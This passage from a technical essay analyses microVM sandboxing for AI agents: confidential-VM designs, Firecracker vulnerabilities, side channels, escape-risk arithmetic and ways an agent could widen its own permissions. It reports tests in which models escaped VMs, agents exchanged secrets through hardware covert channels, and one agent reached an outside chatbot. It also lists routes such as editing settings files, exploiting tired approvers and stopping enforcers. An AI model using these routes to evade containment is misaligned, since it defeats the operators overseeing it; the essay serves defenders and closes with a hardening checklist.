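Whole tasks slowed modestly. The team ran 12 tasks six times each with the agent OpenClaw and an OpenAI model. The average time rose from 85.7 to 91.4 seconds with Airlock, and to 95.0 seconds with the ledger. Local work took a third longer, but the agent spent most of its time waiting for the model. The team didn't check whether the agent's answers were correct. The baseline was OpenShell in a single confidential VM, so these figures exclude any slowdown from moving from an ordinary microVM to a confidential one.

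### Omega's single machine

*Trusted AI Agents in the Cloud* (Bodea, Misono and colleagues, 2025) describes Omega, a system that also treats the host as untrusted but keeps many agents and their supervisor in one confidential VM. Omega uses the privilege levels that AMD's processors provide inside a confidential VM. A trusted monitor runs at the highest level and controls which memory the lower levels can use. The software that manages the agents and enforces policy runs at the next level, and the agents run below it. Agents have no direct network access and must send requests to the level above.

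Omega's main argument for running agents in a shared confidential VM is that separate ones take too much time and memory. A confidential VM took about 18 seconds to start on the test server, and AMD's hardware supports only about 500 at once. Omega started agents 181 times faster than separate confidential VMs and used about a tenth of the memory. Agents in the same VM can also exchange messages through shared memory without encrypting them. These figures come from AMD hardware, but Airlock has a similar problem because it needs two realms per agent. In its tests, the supervisor's realm took a third of the memory.

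Omega also protects the model by running it on a confidential graphics processor, so prompts can stay within protected hardware. *When Agents Handle Secrets* (2026), a survey of the field, notes that Arm's realms don't cover the memory of a separate graphics processor. Airlock's tests used a model on OpenAI's servers, so the agent's prompts left the protected machine anyway.

The argument for Airlock is that an agent may attack the software around it. Omega's agents all run at the same privilege level, so the software above them has to keep them apart. A successful attack on that software could expose every agent in the machine. Al Sadi and colleagues add that a monitor inside one confidential VM can't restrict what other machines do with the data it sends them. Omega's threat model also assumes that components keep behaving as expected once the system has validated them, while Airlock is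 designed for agents that may control their own kernels.

The evidence for Omega's isolation is also weaker than the design suggests. The prototype that Bodea and colleagues tested didn't include the privilege-level isolation, and they estimated its overhead separately. They tested the policy engine against five kinds of attack, which succeeded in about 98 percent of attempts without a policy and never with one, although stopping one kind required a person to refuse the action. The researchers wrote the policies for these particular attacks, so the result is little evidence that the engine would stop attacks a policy's author hasn't foreseen.

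The choice may depend on the processor. Abdollahi and colleagues expect that Intel could support Airlock by changing its firmware, but think AMD's design would be harder to adapt. As an alternative, they suggest running the supervisor at a higher privilege level within the same confidential VM, which is close to Omega's arrangement. They also mention moving it to a separate processor on the network card, an approach NVIDIA promotes.

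### What Airlock leaves out

Airlock's guarantees assume that the processor and its firmware work correctly and that nobody attacks the hardware physically. They also don't cover denial of service, because the host schedules both realms and can stop the agent's work at any time.

Covert channels carry information through something not meant for communication. Airlock reduces the number of these channels but doesn't eliminate them. For example, the agent's realm still has to hand control to the host when it reads certain device settings. An agent working with a compromised host could encode a secret in the values or timing of these requests, and the host could send it on.

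Stored data need separate protection, since a malicious host could replace the disk's contents with an older version. When the team added ShieldFS, a file system that detects this, direct reads on the board fell from 112 to 14 MB per second. They attribute the drop to the board's lack of encryption hardware and expect a much smaller loss on production machines.

The design also depends on the user's rules and credentials reaching the supervisor safely. On a developer's laptop, host malware might capture a token as the developer types it, before the supervisor's realm can protect it.

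Finally, Abdollahi and colleagues exclude the misuse of authorized remote services. If the policy lets the agent open pull requests on GitHub, the supervisor will supply the real token even for a pull request that contains private code, and the ledger will record the connection.

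## Crux one: does the virtual machine hold against a capable agent?

Rules enforced outside the microVM constrain the agent only while it stays inside. Even Airlock, which moves the rules and keys off the host, relies on the processor and firmware to keep the agent's machine separate from the supervisor's. All the microVM designs therefore depend to some degree on the virtual machine's isolation, however good their policies are.

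### What has to work correctly

An escape needs a mistake in at least one of these places:

- The processor has to keep the guest in guest mode and apply both address translations to every memory access.
- The hypervisor has to fill in the host's address table correctly and handle every exit safely.
- The VMM has to check each request that the guest sends to a virtual device.
- The host's kernel has to carry out the VMM's system calls safely.
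- Every other host program that reads data from the guest has to withstand hostile input. These programs include file servers, proxies and the parser that reads the agent's patch.

What an agent gains from a bug depends on where the bug is. A bug in KVM can give the agent control of the host's kernel, and therefore of the jailer's restrictions and the system-call filter. A bug in one of Firecracker's virtual devices gives the agent control of a process with few permissions, so it still needs a second bug. An agent that takes over the egress proxy may not need a second bug, since the proxy already has the real credentials and an internet connection.

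Most features that make a sandbox convenient add host code for the agent to attack:

| Convenience | What the host also has to get right |
|---|---|
| Ordinary networking | Software that interprets and forwards the guest's network packets |
| A shared folder | A file server that handles names, links and permissions |
| A screen or a shared clipboard | Code that processes images or text from the guest |
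| Faster virtual devices | Additional VMM code for communicating with the guest |
| Quick starts from snapshots | Code that saves and restores the state of every device |
| Recovery of idle memory | Code that acts on the guest's reports about its own memory |
| Credentials added outside the guest | A proxy that decrypts and rewrites web requests |

Leaving out a feature doesn't always reduce the number of parts an agent could attack. Tracekit Box has no network card or shared folder, but it needs a proxy and a patch parser instead. Fuzzing found nine faults, six of them in the proxy.

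### Two Firecracker bulletins from 2026

Firecracker has few devices and a second layer of confinement around them, so it should be among the harder VMMs to escape from. But AWS published two important security bulletins about it in the first four months of 2026.

The later one, AWS's *CVE-2026-5747* (2026), appeared on April 7 and concerns the PCI transport, one way of connecting virtual devices to the guest. Firecracker could write outside the memory reserved for this purpose, so a user with root access in the guest might crash the VMM or possibly run code on the host. The flaw affected versions 1.13.0 to 1.14.3 and 1.15.0, and AWS fixed it in 1.14.4 and 1.15.1. NIST, which runs the US government's vulnerability database, lists the same versions and conditions, but Amazon supplied the entry, so it isn't an independent check.

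Running code on the host required conditions beyond root access, and AWS gives a custom guest kernel and specific snapshot configurations as examples. AWS also says the flaw affected none of its services. These limits are less reassuring for agents than for most other workloads. Docker's product, for example, routinely gives the agent root access. If a threat model assumes that the agent controls its own kernel, the custom-kernel condition should probably count as met too.

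The PCI transport is also off by default, so operators who never turned it on were not exposed to the flaw. AWS warns that turning the transport off may slow down input and output.

AWS's *CVE-2026-1386* (January 23, 2026) describes a flaw in the jailer, which AWS calls a second line of defense in case someone escapes from the microVM. Under certain circumstances, the flaw let a user overwrite any file on the host. It affected version 1.14.0 and all versions up to 1.13.1, and AWS fixed it in 1.14.1 and 1.13.2. AWS's own services were safe because they restrict access to the host and to the jailer's folder. Operators who couldn't upgrade could get similar protection by setting the folder's permissions so that only trusted users could open it.

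The bulletins make a good case for layered isolation, provided the operator maintains each layer. An agent that exploited the PCI flaw would presumably end up in the Firecracker process, where the filter and the jailer still restrict it. The jailer also had a flaw, but ordinary file permissions were enough to block it. An operator who leaves out the jailer, as the first version of Tracekit Box does, has one fewer layer of protection against the next VMM bug.

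Operators who installed the January fix were still exposed to the flaw that AWS announced in April if they used the PCI transport. AWS released the April fix only for the 1.14 and 1.15 series, so anyone still on 1.13 had to move to a newer series or turn the transport off. AWS also asks people who maintain modified copies of Firecracker to add the fixes themselves. Customers of a sandbox company may have to wait for that company to do so, and in the meantime attackers can use the published fix to find the flaw.

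### Tests with capable models

*Quantifying Frontier LLM Capabilities for Container Sandbox Escape* (Marchand, O Cathain and colleagues, 2026) found that leading models can escape from containers with known weaknesses, and that the best of them solved every task in the benchmark at least once. *VMs won't contain cyber-capable agents*, an August 2026 post by the security firm Trail of Bits, reports that an agent repeatedly escaped from an ordinary QEMU virtual machine but did not escape from Firecracker in the time it had.

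Marchand and colleagues, most of whom work at the UK AI Security Institute, first tested models from 2025, including GPT-5, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5. They later added Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Mythos Preview, GPT-5.4 Pro and GPT-5.5. Only Mythos Preview solved every task. Trail of Bits tested only GPT 5.6-Cyber. Neither publication covers a newer model, but OpenAI has since run its own tests. Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI's isolated red-team AI agents built a hidden CPU cache channel* reports that those tests included the "upcoming" GPT-6 Astra Cyber and an internal model.

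The benchmark doesn't show how likely an agent is to escape a microVM, because the researchers planted the weaknesses themselves, ran no monitoring that might have caught the agent, and excluded attacks on the hypervisor. Their results still support the UK National Cyber Security Centre's advice, which they cite, to use a hypervisor as a minimum and add container restrictions inside it.

The Trail of Bits test is closer to the question, although it involved one developer's machine and an agent explicitly told to escape. QEMU is also much larger than Firecracker. The result is strong evidence that virtual machines are not all equally safe, but weak evidence that Firecracker is safe, because one failed, time-limited attempt doesn't rule out success with more time. Trail of Bits recommends a VMM built for security, a Linux distribution that delivers fixes quickly, a limit on how long the agent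 can work and a fresh environment for each use. The advice about distributions will be unwelcome to operators who choose older, stable systems because they change slowly.

### A proof about one hypervisor

Formal verification tries to rule out flaws that tests miss by mathematically proving properties of a program for every possible input and state. AWS has applied it to the Nitro Isolation Engine, a small component that keeps virtual machines separate on AWS computers that use the company's Graviton5 processor.

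In *Nitro Isolation Engine*, Mulligan (2025) explains that the engine sits beneath the rest of the Nitro hypervisor and controls the address tables that decide which physical memory each guest can reach. The rest of the hypervisor can change those tables only through the engine and can't read customers' data directly. This is close to what Anderson wanted in 1972. The engine is small enough to analyze thoroughly, and a bug in the much larger rest of the hypervisor shouldn't expose a guest's memory.

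AWS says it has proved three main properties:

- Functional correctness means that each operation does what its specification requires. The proof also rules out crashes and memory errors such as the out-of-bounds write in Firecracker.
- Integrity means that operations on one virtual machine leave the private state of every other virtual machine unchanged.
- Confidentiality means that an observer can't learn a guest's private data by watching what the system does.

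The proof of confidentiality compares two possible states of the whole system, *s* and *t*. Suppose they differ only in a secret key inside guest A, so they look the same to an observer in guest B, written *s* ≈ *t*. For any operation *f* that the proof covers, *f*(*s*) ≈ *f*(*t*), so the two states still look the same afterwards. Applying this repeatedly shows that no sequence of such operations reveals the key. The definition makes an exception for information that the guest is permitted to release, since otherwise a guest could never send anything.

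In December 2025, the models and proofs came to about 260,000 lines, which a program called Isabelle/HOL checks. In a 2026 conference talk, Chong, Dockins and colleagues put the figure at about 330,000 lines and listed what the proofs covered, including the main requests for managing virtual machines, guest power management and part of the handling of memory faults and similar events. Proofs for the management of PCI devices and the virtual interrupt controller were still to come. The lack of PCI proofs is a significant gap because Firecracker's April flaw was also in code for PCI devices, although Firecracker is different software.

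Saidi, in *AWS Nitro Isolation Engine*, calls Nitro the first formally verified cloud hypervisor. That description is generous, because the proof covers part of one component. Saidi acknowledges that the proof assumes a correct Rust compiler and correct hardware. The proof also depends on the specification, because a program can match a specification that omits something important. AWS plans to let third parties inspect the code and proofs, which would help find such omissions.

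A customer can also run a proven hypervisor without having proven boundaries between its agents. Suppose a company rents a Graviton5 machine and uses Firecracker to run 50 agents on it. The engine separates this machine from other customers' machines, but Firecracker and KVM separate the agents from one another. The proof doesn't cover Firecracker, KVM or the egress proxy.

### Side channels

A side channel reveals information through a side effect of a computation, such as the time it takes. AWS gives the example of a program that checks a password one character at a time and stops at the first mistake. It takes slightly longer when the first character is right, so an attacker who can time it precisely can work out the password character by character. Two guests on one processor may share caches, which are small, fast memories for recently used data, so one guest's activity can affect the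 other's timing. The host's address table can't prevent this because the attacker never reads the victim's memory.

AWS's publications disagree about how much a microVM helps. AWS's *Agent Sandbox on EKS*, a guide from its AWS Labs project, compares three levels of isolation for agents. The strongest combines Kata Containers with Firecracker, and AWS claims it protects against "hardware-level side channels" because each sandbox has its own virtual machine. AWS lists this level as a future addition to the guide's software.

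Firecracker's own guidance is more cautious. Its *Production Host Setup Recommendations* strongly recommends that operators who serve several customers turn off simultaneous multithreading (SMT), which lets a processor core run two threads at once. Those threads share the core's caches, and the advice implies that a microVM alone is not enough to stop side channels. Firecracker's developers also state that the security of its microVMs depends on a well-configured Linux host.

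Weissman, Tiemann and colleagues (2023) examined AWS's earlier claim that Firecracker protects customers' functions from one another's side channels. They found that Firecracker relies entirely on the host and guest kernels to defend against such attacks on the processor. The Flatcar project, which makes a version of Linux for running containers, warns that software can't fully fix some flaws in Intel processors unless the operator turns off simultaneous multithreading (SMT). Flatcar leaves SMT on by default because turning it off can make a computer much slower. The claim in the AWS Labs guide is therefore too strong, since the protection depends on how the operator sets up the host.

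AWS's main cloud service, EC2, is an example of a careful setup. AWS's *The EC2 approach to preventing side-channels* explains that most EC2 virtual machines get whole processor cores for as long as they run on a host, so customers don't share a core's own caches. On the cheaper "burstable" machines, customers can take turns on a core, and the hypervisor clears one customer's traces before the next begins. Some sizes of machine can still share parts of the processor's largest cache, though not at the same moment. Customers who find that unacceptable can pay for hardware that no other customer uses. However, these measures don't separate two agents that one customer runs in microVMs on the same rented machine.

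Agents can also cooperate to pass secrets between virtual machines, whereas the victim of a side-channel attack is unaware of the leak. According to Tom's Hardware, OpenAI put agents in separate microVMs on shared hosts and asked them to exchange test secrets without a network or shared writable files. The agents did so through the shared hardware. In most of these tests, OpenAI pointed the agents to the channel or told them how to use it, and most of the channels were slow, so an unprompted agent would have found this considerably harder.

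Slow channels are still a problem for designs that split a task between sandboxes. A company might give private files to one agent and an internet connection to another, assuming the two can't communicate. Over a channel that carries one bit per second, the first agent could send the second a 256-bit key in a little over four minutes. The simplest remedy is to run the two agents on different physical machines. A developer with a single agent on a laptop can mostly ignore the problem unless another untrusted program runs beside it.

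### OpenAI's defenses

OpenAI has stopped relying on the virtual machine as its main barrier during training. The company's *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on October 23, 2026, describes how it contains models that may not have completed their safety training. Campbell (2026) reports in *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* that these models no longer have internet access while they train.

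Diario TI's *OpenAI aísla de Internet el entrenamiento de sus modelos más avanzados* reports that OpenAI also runs most of its evaluations offline. To let models practice searching and browsing, it built an "offline world" of stored web pages. The models work in restricted containers and lightweight virtual machines, surrounded by identity checks, traffic filters and network segmentation. Other software is supposed to stop a run when it detects dangerous activity. The system isn't completely cut off, because OpenAI needs some connections to operate and monitor its experiments.

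OpenAI then had teams of its strongest models attack isolated copies of this infrastructure, giving them source code and configuration details that an outside attacker would usually lack. The agents found escapes from virtual machines and a serious flaw in Brotli, a compression library. The Brotli flaw affects Envoy, a widely used proxy, and is another example of the risk in host programs that handle untrusted data. Campbell reports that OpenAI disclosed the virtual-machine flaws and that they were then fixed, but outside evaluators say they haven't verified all the fixes.

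In some tests, OpenAI assumed that an agent had left its sandbox, got past the monitors and taken full control of its host, then checked whether the agent could still reach the internet. More operators should do this, because it forces them to ask what an escaped agent would find on the host and which other machines it could contact from there.

The September incident in which an agent reached an outside chatbot shows that a safeguard can be in place and still fail. Diario TI reports that OpenAI's monitoring detected the agent's behavior in under 15 minutes, but the automatic stop didn't work. A person ended the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI has since blocked that route at two independent layers. OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) concludes that the company should not rely on sandboxing alone to contain highly capable models.

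A company can't apply all of this to ordinary coding agents, because they need some live connections to do their jobs. But it could remove one of those connections by keeping an approved copy of the packages on its own network.

### Small risks over many runs

Even a very reliable boundary can fail if enough agents test it. Suppose each run has an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of ending in an escape. Nobody has measured the real figure. If *p* is the chance per run and *n* the number of runs, the chance of at least one escape is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*. For 100,000 runs, this is about 63 percent.

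Now suppose that a second layer independently stops 99 of every 100 escapes, which lowers *p* to 1 in 10 million:

| Number of runs | One layer | With the second layer |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 9.5% | 0.1% |
| 100,000 | 63% | 1.0% |
| 1,000,000 | More than 99.9% | 9.5% |

A developer who runs a few jobs a day could accept the risk in the first column, but a cloud service with millions of runs could not. Tests can't easily establish that a risk is this low. Under the same assumption of independence, an operator would need about 300,000 runs without an escape to be 95 percent confident that the chance of an escape per run is below 1 in 100,000. The agents in those runs would have to try as hard to escape as the ones the operator is worried about.

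Real escapes are unlikely to be independent. Many hosts run the same version of Firecracker and the same kernel, so an exploit that works on one will often work on the rest. A service might have no escapes for years and then a large number in a week. Layers can also fail together. If an agent took over the host's kernel, both the jailer and the system-call filter would fail. For a large service, it therefore matters how quickly the operator can patch every host, and whether it can stop all its agents while it does so.

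## Crux two: can the agent change its own permissions?

A flawless virtual machine is little help if the agent can get its own rules relaxed. That could happen in four ways:

- The agent writes the rules itself, for example by editing a file that the host reads.
- The agent gets a person or another program to write them.
- The agent disables the program that enforces them.
- The agent leaves the rules alone and gains the use of somebody else's authority.

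Each way an agent could gain more access needs its own safeguards. For example, keeping the rules on the host stops the agent from editing them, but it doesn't stop a tired developer from approving every request for more access.

### Rules in the guest and rules on the host

Some sandboxes keep their rules inside the virtual machine. *Network Policy*, the documentation for a small open-source sandbox that runs the agent OpenClaw, describes a firewall inside the virtual machine. To permit another destination, the user logs in to the machine and adds a rule with administrator rights. An agent with the same rights could add one too. By default, the setup script restores the standard rules each time the user runs it, which helps the next session but not the current one. The firewall still helps against mistakes and against an agent that can't gain administrator rights.

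An agent can't change rules kept on the host unless it escapes its virtual machine. With Docker, developers set network rules by running a command on the host, and an organization's rules override those on a developer's own machine. Airlock, by Abdollahi and colleagues, runs the supervisor in a separate, protected virtual machine, and the program that decides on file requests accepts rules only from inside that machine. The supervisor opens the connection to the agent's machine and accepts none in the other direction, so the agent can't connect to the programs that load the rules. Once installed, the policy on which machines may share memory can't be changed, even by the host.

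Keeping the rules outside the guest isn't enough if a remote service can change them. Blaxel, a hosted sandbox provider, lets customers change the list of permitted sites while a sandbox is running. Anyone with the customer's account credentials could presumably do the same, so those credentials have to stay out of the sandbox.

### Settings files in the project

Developers like to keep a sandbox's settings file in the project folder with the code, so that their colleagues get the same setup. But the agent can usually write to that folder. If it changes the settings file, the current session may be unaffected because the host has already read the file. At the next start, the host reads the changed version and enforces the rules the agent wrote.

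Docker's *Sandbox environment files* describes an experimental feature in which a file called `sbxenv.yaml` lists the agent, folders, credentials and tools for a sandbox. The file can also contain commands that run on the host, so an agent that could edit it might be able to run commands there as well as reach more sites. Docker advises developers to keep the file in a folder that the sandbox doesn't share. If the file is in the project's top folder, Docker makes it read-only for the agent by default, but this protection isn't reliable in a subfolder. Developers can also turn the protection off, which Docker recommends only if they trust the agent to choose commands for the host.

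As another safeguard, Docker shows the developer a plan before it applies the settings file. The plan lists host commands, credentials, shared folders and other changes outside the sandbox. If it includes host commands, Docker asks for approval at every start, unless the developer has told it to remember the answer until the commands change. The plan shows the text of each command but not the contents of any script the command calls, so those scripts need the same protection as the settings file. An automated build can approve the plan with the `--force` option, in which case no person checks it.

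Firebrick's *A fireproof room for your coding agent* presents an open-source microVM sandbox that shares the project folder with the guest and reads its settings from `.firebrick.yml`. Developers who keep that file in the shared folder should check whether the agent can write to it.

Stacklok's *Your AI agent doesn't deserve root access* promotes Brood Box, a microVM sandbox with a review of the agent's changes. According to a mirrored copy of Brood Box's documentation, only the operator, not a project's settings file, can turn on "direct mode", in which the agent's edits go straight to the real files without review. The project file generally overrides the user's other default settings, so those may not have the same protection.

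Tracekit Box lets a patch change its own settings only with the developer's explicit consent. Ghosh extends this rule to other files that affect the next session, such as `.envrc`, which can set environment variables when a developer enters the folder. His integration for GitHub's build servers never gives this consent, so an unattended job can't change these files in the project.

AI tools' configuration files need protection as well as the sandbox's own settings. Docker lists them among the project files that can take effect without anyone deciding to run them. An agent could use such a file to influence another agent that the developer later starts without a sandbox.

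### Asking a person for more access

A strict list of permitted sites will sometimes block a site that the job needs. The University of Cambridge's *Docker Sandboxes for agentic AI* tells developers to find the blocked request in a log and permit the site if the project really needs it. The agent can't run the command that permits a site, but it still influences its own rules because it chose the site, or injected text led it to.

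The damage from a mistaken approval depends partly on how long the approval lasts. NVIDIA recommends approving one-off requests individually instead of adding permanent rules. In Tracekit Box, a person can approve only the waiting request or extend the approval to the rest of the job. A list of permanently allowed sites tends to grow, because a missing site stops work immediately while an unnecessary one causes no noticeable trouble. Docker describes its local rules as set per machine, so a developer should check whether a site permitted for one project becomes available to others.

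What the person sees also matters. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) proposes a design for agents that manage services on a Kubernetes cluster. A gateway between the agent and its tools holds any risky action until a person has seen who asked for it, the reason, the exact details and a preview of the effect. The reason is the least trustworthy of these if the agent wrote it. The gateway computes a hash of the tool's name and the action's exact details. The approval expires, and it is valid only for an action with the same hash, so permission to restart the checkout service can't be used to restart a database.

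In the same design, the model reads each tool's description, and whoever runs the tool could add instructions to that description after a person has approved it. The gateway therefore keeps a hash of the approved description and blocks the tool if the description changes.

Good evidence on how quickly people's attention declines is hard to find. One developer, Stapelberg (2026), writes in *Coding Agent VMs on NixOS with microvm.nix* that reviewing each command quickly became tedious, so he set up virtual machines to avoid it. Podala Narasimha lists approval fatigue as a drawback of his design but doesn't measure it. Claude Code's 93 percent approval rate doesn't show how often people approved something they should have refused, because it may only mean that most requests were harmless. A better test would mix known harmful requests with ordinary ones and measure whether people miss more of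 the harmful ones as the number of requests grows.

Docker avoids much of the problem by letting the agent act without prompts inside the microVM, since Docker considers the sandbox the safety boundary. Handling the remaining requests is safer with a limit that no single approval can exceed, like the fixed check behind OpenShell's reviewer. An organization's rules can set this limit if the developer who answers the request can't change them.

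### Programs that start sandboxes

Often an orchestrator, rather than the user, starts the sandboxes. The orchestrator, which may itself be an agent, divides a large job into smaller ones and creates a sandbox for each. It then reads the results, which could contain injected instructions to create a new sandbox with more access.

Buddy's *Configuration* says AI agents can configure its sandboxes through the Model Context Protocol (MCP). Whether this is safe depends on the limits the user has set on the agent's account.

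Ghosh's Tracekit Box lets an orchestrator create sandboxes through MCP, but each request can only narrow the settings the operator chose beforehand. The orchestrator can ask for a shorter list of sites, a folder within one the operator named, or less memory. If it asks for anything more, Tracekit Box rejects the request and reports which setting it would have widened. This is better than quietly removing the excess, because the operator learns that a request exceeded the limits.

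The orchestrator can control only the sandboxes it created. It can't apply an agent's changes to the real project or export the signed record, so a person has to do both. These limits work only if the orchestrator has no other way to give Tracekit Box instructions. If it can run shell commands under the daemon's user account, it could bypass the limits and approve its own connections, so Ghosh tells operators to run the orchestrator as a different user.

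### The narrowing rule

Each layer of policy can be treated as the set of things it permits. Under the narrowing rule, the agent may do something only if every layer permits it. The effective permission *E* is therefore the intersection of all *n* layers:

*E* = *L*₁ ∩ *L*₂ ∩ … ∩ *L*ₙ

Adding a layer changes *E* to *E* ∩ *L*ₙ₊₁, which contains nothing outside *E*. Even a hostile agent that wrote the new layer could at worst block some of its own work.

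Suppose the operator, the project and the current stage of the job each have a list of permitted sites:

| Site | Operator's list | Project's list | Current stage's list | Permitted by all three |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| pypi.org | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| github.com | Yes | No | No | No |
| model.example | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| files.example | No | Yes | Yes | No |

The operator's list permits three sites. Applying the project's list as well leaves pypi.org and model.example, and then applying the stage's list leaves only model.example. The project's and stage's lists both include files.example, but the agent can't reach it because the operator's list doesn't include it.

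If the product instead adds the lists together, the agent can reach all four sites. If the last list replaces the others, the agent can reach model.example and files.example. In both cases, someone who controls only the last list can give the agent access to a site that the operator left out.

Bike4Mind's *Sandbox Configuration* describes a sandbox that isn't a microVM. The project's settings override the user's general ones, and a local file overrides both. If the local file lists permitted sites, that list completely replaces the earlier one. Git ignores the local file, so a reviewer who relies on Git to show the agent's changes would miss a change to it. The sandbox therefore has to prevent the agent from writing to that file.

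GitLab's *Remote execution environment sandbox* offers a choice. GitLab runs agents on its build servers inside Anthropic's sandbox-runtime, again without a microVM, and both administrators and projects can list permitted and blocked sites. Let *A* and *D* be the administrator's permitted and blocked sites, and *a* and *d* the project's. If a block always overrides a permission, the two modes work like this:

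- In flexible mode, the agent can reach (*A* ∪ *a*) minus (*D* ∪ *d*), so the project can add access.
- In strict mode, GitLab ignores *a*, and the agent can reach *A* minus (*D* ∪ *d*). The project can only remove access.

The blocked lists add together in both modes, which is consistent with narrowing because a longer blocked list permits less.

Airlock applies the narrowing rule to files. Its policy engine loads basic rules from its own disk before the agent's machine starts, and the user's policy then adds more layers. Each layer names the user accounts it covers, and the engine allows a request only if every layer that names the requesting account allows it. An account that no layer names would otherwise pass this test for every request, so Abdollahi and colleagues have the engine refuse all requests from such an account.

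The rule doesn't protect a layer from deletion, and removing a layer can enlarge *E* but not shrink it, so the operator's own layer has to be strict enough without the others. The agent also mustn't be able to choose which layers apply to it. Airlock is weak here because its file rules rely on the agent's kernel to report which account is making a request. A new layer also might not affect access that the agent is already using. Airlock's engine fixes the rights to a file when a program opens it, so a stricter rule would apply only to files opened afterwards.

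| Product or design | How a later layer combines with earlier ones | Can the later layer add access? |
|---|---|---|
| Tracekit Box, requests from an orchestrator | It must stay within the operator's settings | No |
| Airlock, file policies | Every layer that names the account must agree | No |
| GitLab, strict mode | The project can only tighten the administrator's settings | No |
| GitLab, flexible mode | The lists of permitted sites add together | Yes |
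| Docker, environment files | Most lists add together, and later single values replace earlier ones | Yes, if someone approves the plan |
| Bike4Mind | Later lists replace earlier ones | Yes |

Docker's way of combining files can accidentally make a shared folder writable, even without an attacker. This happens when a later file replaces the entry for an extra shared folder and leaves out the read-only setting. Clone mode gives the agent a private copy of the main project, but it doesn't cover extra folders.

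Narrowing can be inconvenient because a team that needs access to a new site has to ask the operator, even if everyone agrees that the site is harmless. GitLab's flexible mode and Docker's plans exist because developers don't want to wait for an administrator. That can be reasonable if trusted people control the project's settings, but not if the agent can change them.

### Disabling the enforcer

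An agent could also stop the program that enforces the rules instead of changing them. Tracekit Box guards against this by running its enforcer on the host and blocking access if the enforcer stops.

Even a well-protected enforcer doesn't help if the job can start without it. GitLab's sandbox needs certain features from the operating system and the container image. If they are missing, GitLab by default prints a warning and runs the agent without the sandbox. The network rules then don't apply, so the agent can contact any site its build server can reach. This default keeps jobs running, but an administrator who has written a strict policy may not notice that a job ran without it.

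Administrators can require the sandbox, so that a job fails if the sandbox isn't available. A project can't turn this requirement off in its settings file. However, GitLab warns that the requirement only checks for the sandbox command, `srt`, so the operator has to supply the sandbox program as well as the rules. If a project supplies its own container image or setup script, it controls which program has that name, and GitLab can't guarantee isolation.

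Blaxel's proxy is harder to remove, because customers can't fully disable it on a sandbox created with it. They can still change which sites it permits, so they also need to know who can edit that list.

### The confused deputy

A confused deputy is a trusted program that someone induces to use its authority on their behalf. Suppose an employee is allowed to see only test systems, while the company's operations agent is also allowed to read production logs. The employee asks the agent for a production log and gets it. The agent stays within its permissions and nobody changes a rule, but the employee gets access that the company had denied them. A stranger who plants instructions in a log file can use the agent the same way.

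Podala Narasimha applies narrowing to people as well as programs. When a user gives the agent a task, the gateway exchanges the user's login token for a more limited one that names both the user and the agent. Tools then allow only what both may do, so the employee in the example gets only test logs.

This helps less when the user has broad permissions. If an administrator asks the agent to read a log that contains hidden instructions, *U* includes nearly everything, so only the agent's own limits restrict what it can do. Some tasks start from an automatic alert and have no human user, so the design gives each alert a service identity, and somebody has to decide how much authority that identity gets.

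MicroVM sandboxes have deputies too. One is the SSH agent that Docker makes available to the guest. Another is a tool that runs on the host through MCP, which could read a file that the agent can't. GitLab has a setting that gives the agent access to every Unix socket, a type of channel between programs on one machine. GitLab leaves this setting off by default, which is sensible because many system services accept commands through these sockets.

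An agent with few permissions could also use one with more as a deputy, by altering the instructions or scripts in a folder that Docker lets their sandboxes share. Making the folder read-only in the second agent's sandbox doesn't prevent this, because that agent still reads the altered instructions. Docker therefore considers all sandboxes that share the folder to be inside one trust boundary.

Docker's documentation describes this folder as read-only by default in the main text but writable by default in a diagram, so developers should choose the setting themselves. Old sandboxes keep the access they started with, so developers also need to recreate them.

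### Admission rules on Kubernetes

The Kubernetes design combines these safeguards for agents that need to change important systems. Every change to the cluster goes through a central program, the API server. Programs identify themselves to it with a token for a service account, which is an account for software rather than a person.

Kubernetes normally gives each running workload a token for contacting the API server. Podala Narasimha leaves this token out of the sandboxes where agents run code, because that code has no reason to contact the API server. Malicious code that takes over a sandbox therefore has no token to use. As a backup, a monitor on the host machine kills any process in the sandbox that tries to open the path where the token would normally be.

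The agent itself runs in a separate part of the cluster, with no network route to the API server. It sends requests to the gateway, and separate tool servers hold the tokens that can make changes. A request then has to pass three checks:

1. The gateway looks at the tool and its arguments. It might let the agent change how many copies of a service are running but refuse to reduce the number to zero.
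2. The API server checks the account's role, which lists the actions it may take. An agent's role excludes reading secrets, issuing tokens, running commands in other workloads and changing roles, since any of these could lead to further permissions.
3. An admission policy examines the content of the change before the API server saves it.

The example admission policy applies to accounts in the "agents" namespace, a named section of the cluster. It stops them from changing services in the namespaces that run Kubernetes itself or in their own namespace. Without the second restriction, an agent could edit its own service definition to give itself a different account or remove its restrictions. The policy also forbids deleting services or reducing them to zero copies. If the API server can't evaluate the policy, it refuses the change.

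The API server enforces this policy, so it also applies to an agent that gets its own account's token and bypasses the gateway. Suppose an attacker writes a log entry telling the agent to shut down the checkout service. If the agent obeys and a mistake in the gateway's rules lets the request through, the admission policy should still block it.

The example admission policy covers only two kinds of Kubernetes object, both of which describe running services. The roles have to protect everything else, including the policy itself. The policy also recognizes agents by the name of their account. A tool server in another section has a different name, so Podala Narasimha says the full design needs rules for tool servers as well. He also suggests that an agent could act under the user's identity. The API server would then apparently receive the user's name, and a rule that matches agent accounts would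 not apply.

Permissions outside the cluster need similar care. Cloud providers let a company link a service account to a set of cloud permissions, sometimes through a label on the account. If the agent can edit that label, it might get more cloud access without changing any rule in Kubernetes. Podala Narasimha wants the platform team to control these links. He tested the design only by reasoning through attacks, so nobody yet knows how often it would stop a real attack.

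### A checklist for any sandbox

A reader can check most of this in an afternoon with a test project and worthless credentials:

1. List every place from which the product reads its rules, including project files, the user's home folder and online accounts. Try to change each one from inside the guest.
2. Find out whether any settings file can run commands on the host. If so, keep that file and the scripts it calls outside every folder the agent can write to.
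3. Add a site to the project's settings that the operator's settings don't permit. The sandbox should still block it.
4. Delete the project's settings and restart. The agent should not have more access than the operator's own settings allow.
5. Ask for access to a new site and read the approval request as if you were busy. Check which parts the agent wrote, what exactly you would be approving and when the approval expires.
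6. If another program can create sandboxes, have it request more than the operator allows. The product should refuse, and the program should run under a different user account from the sandbox software.
7. Stop the proxy or supervisor during a job. New connections should fail.
8. Start a job on a machine that lacks the required isolation features. The job should not run.
9. Look for tokens, keys and sockets inside the guest, and find out what each one lets the agent do.
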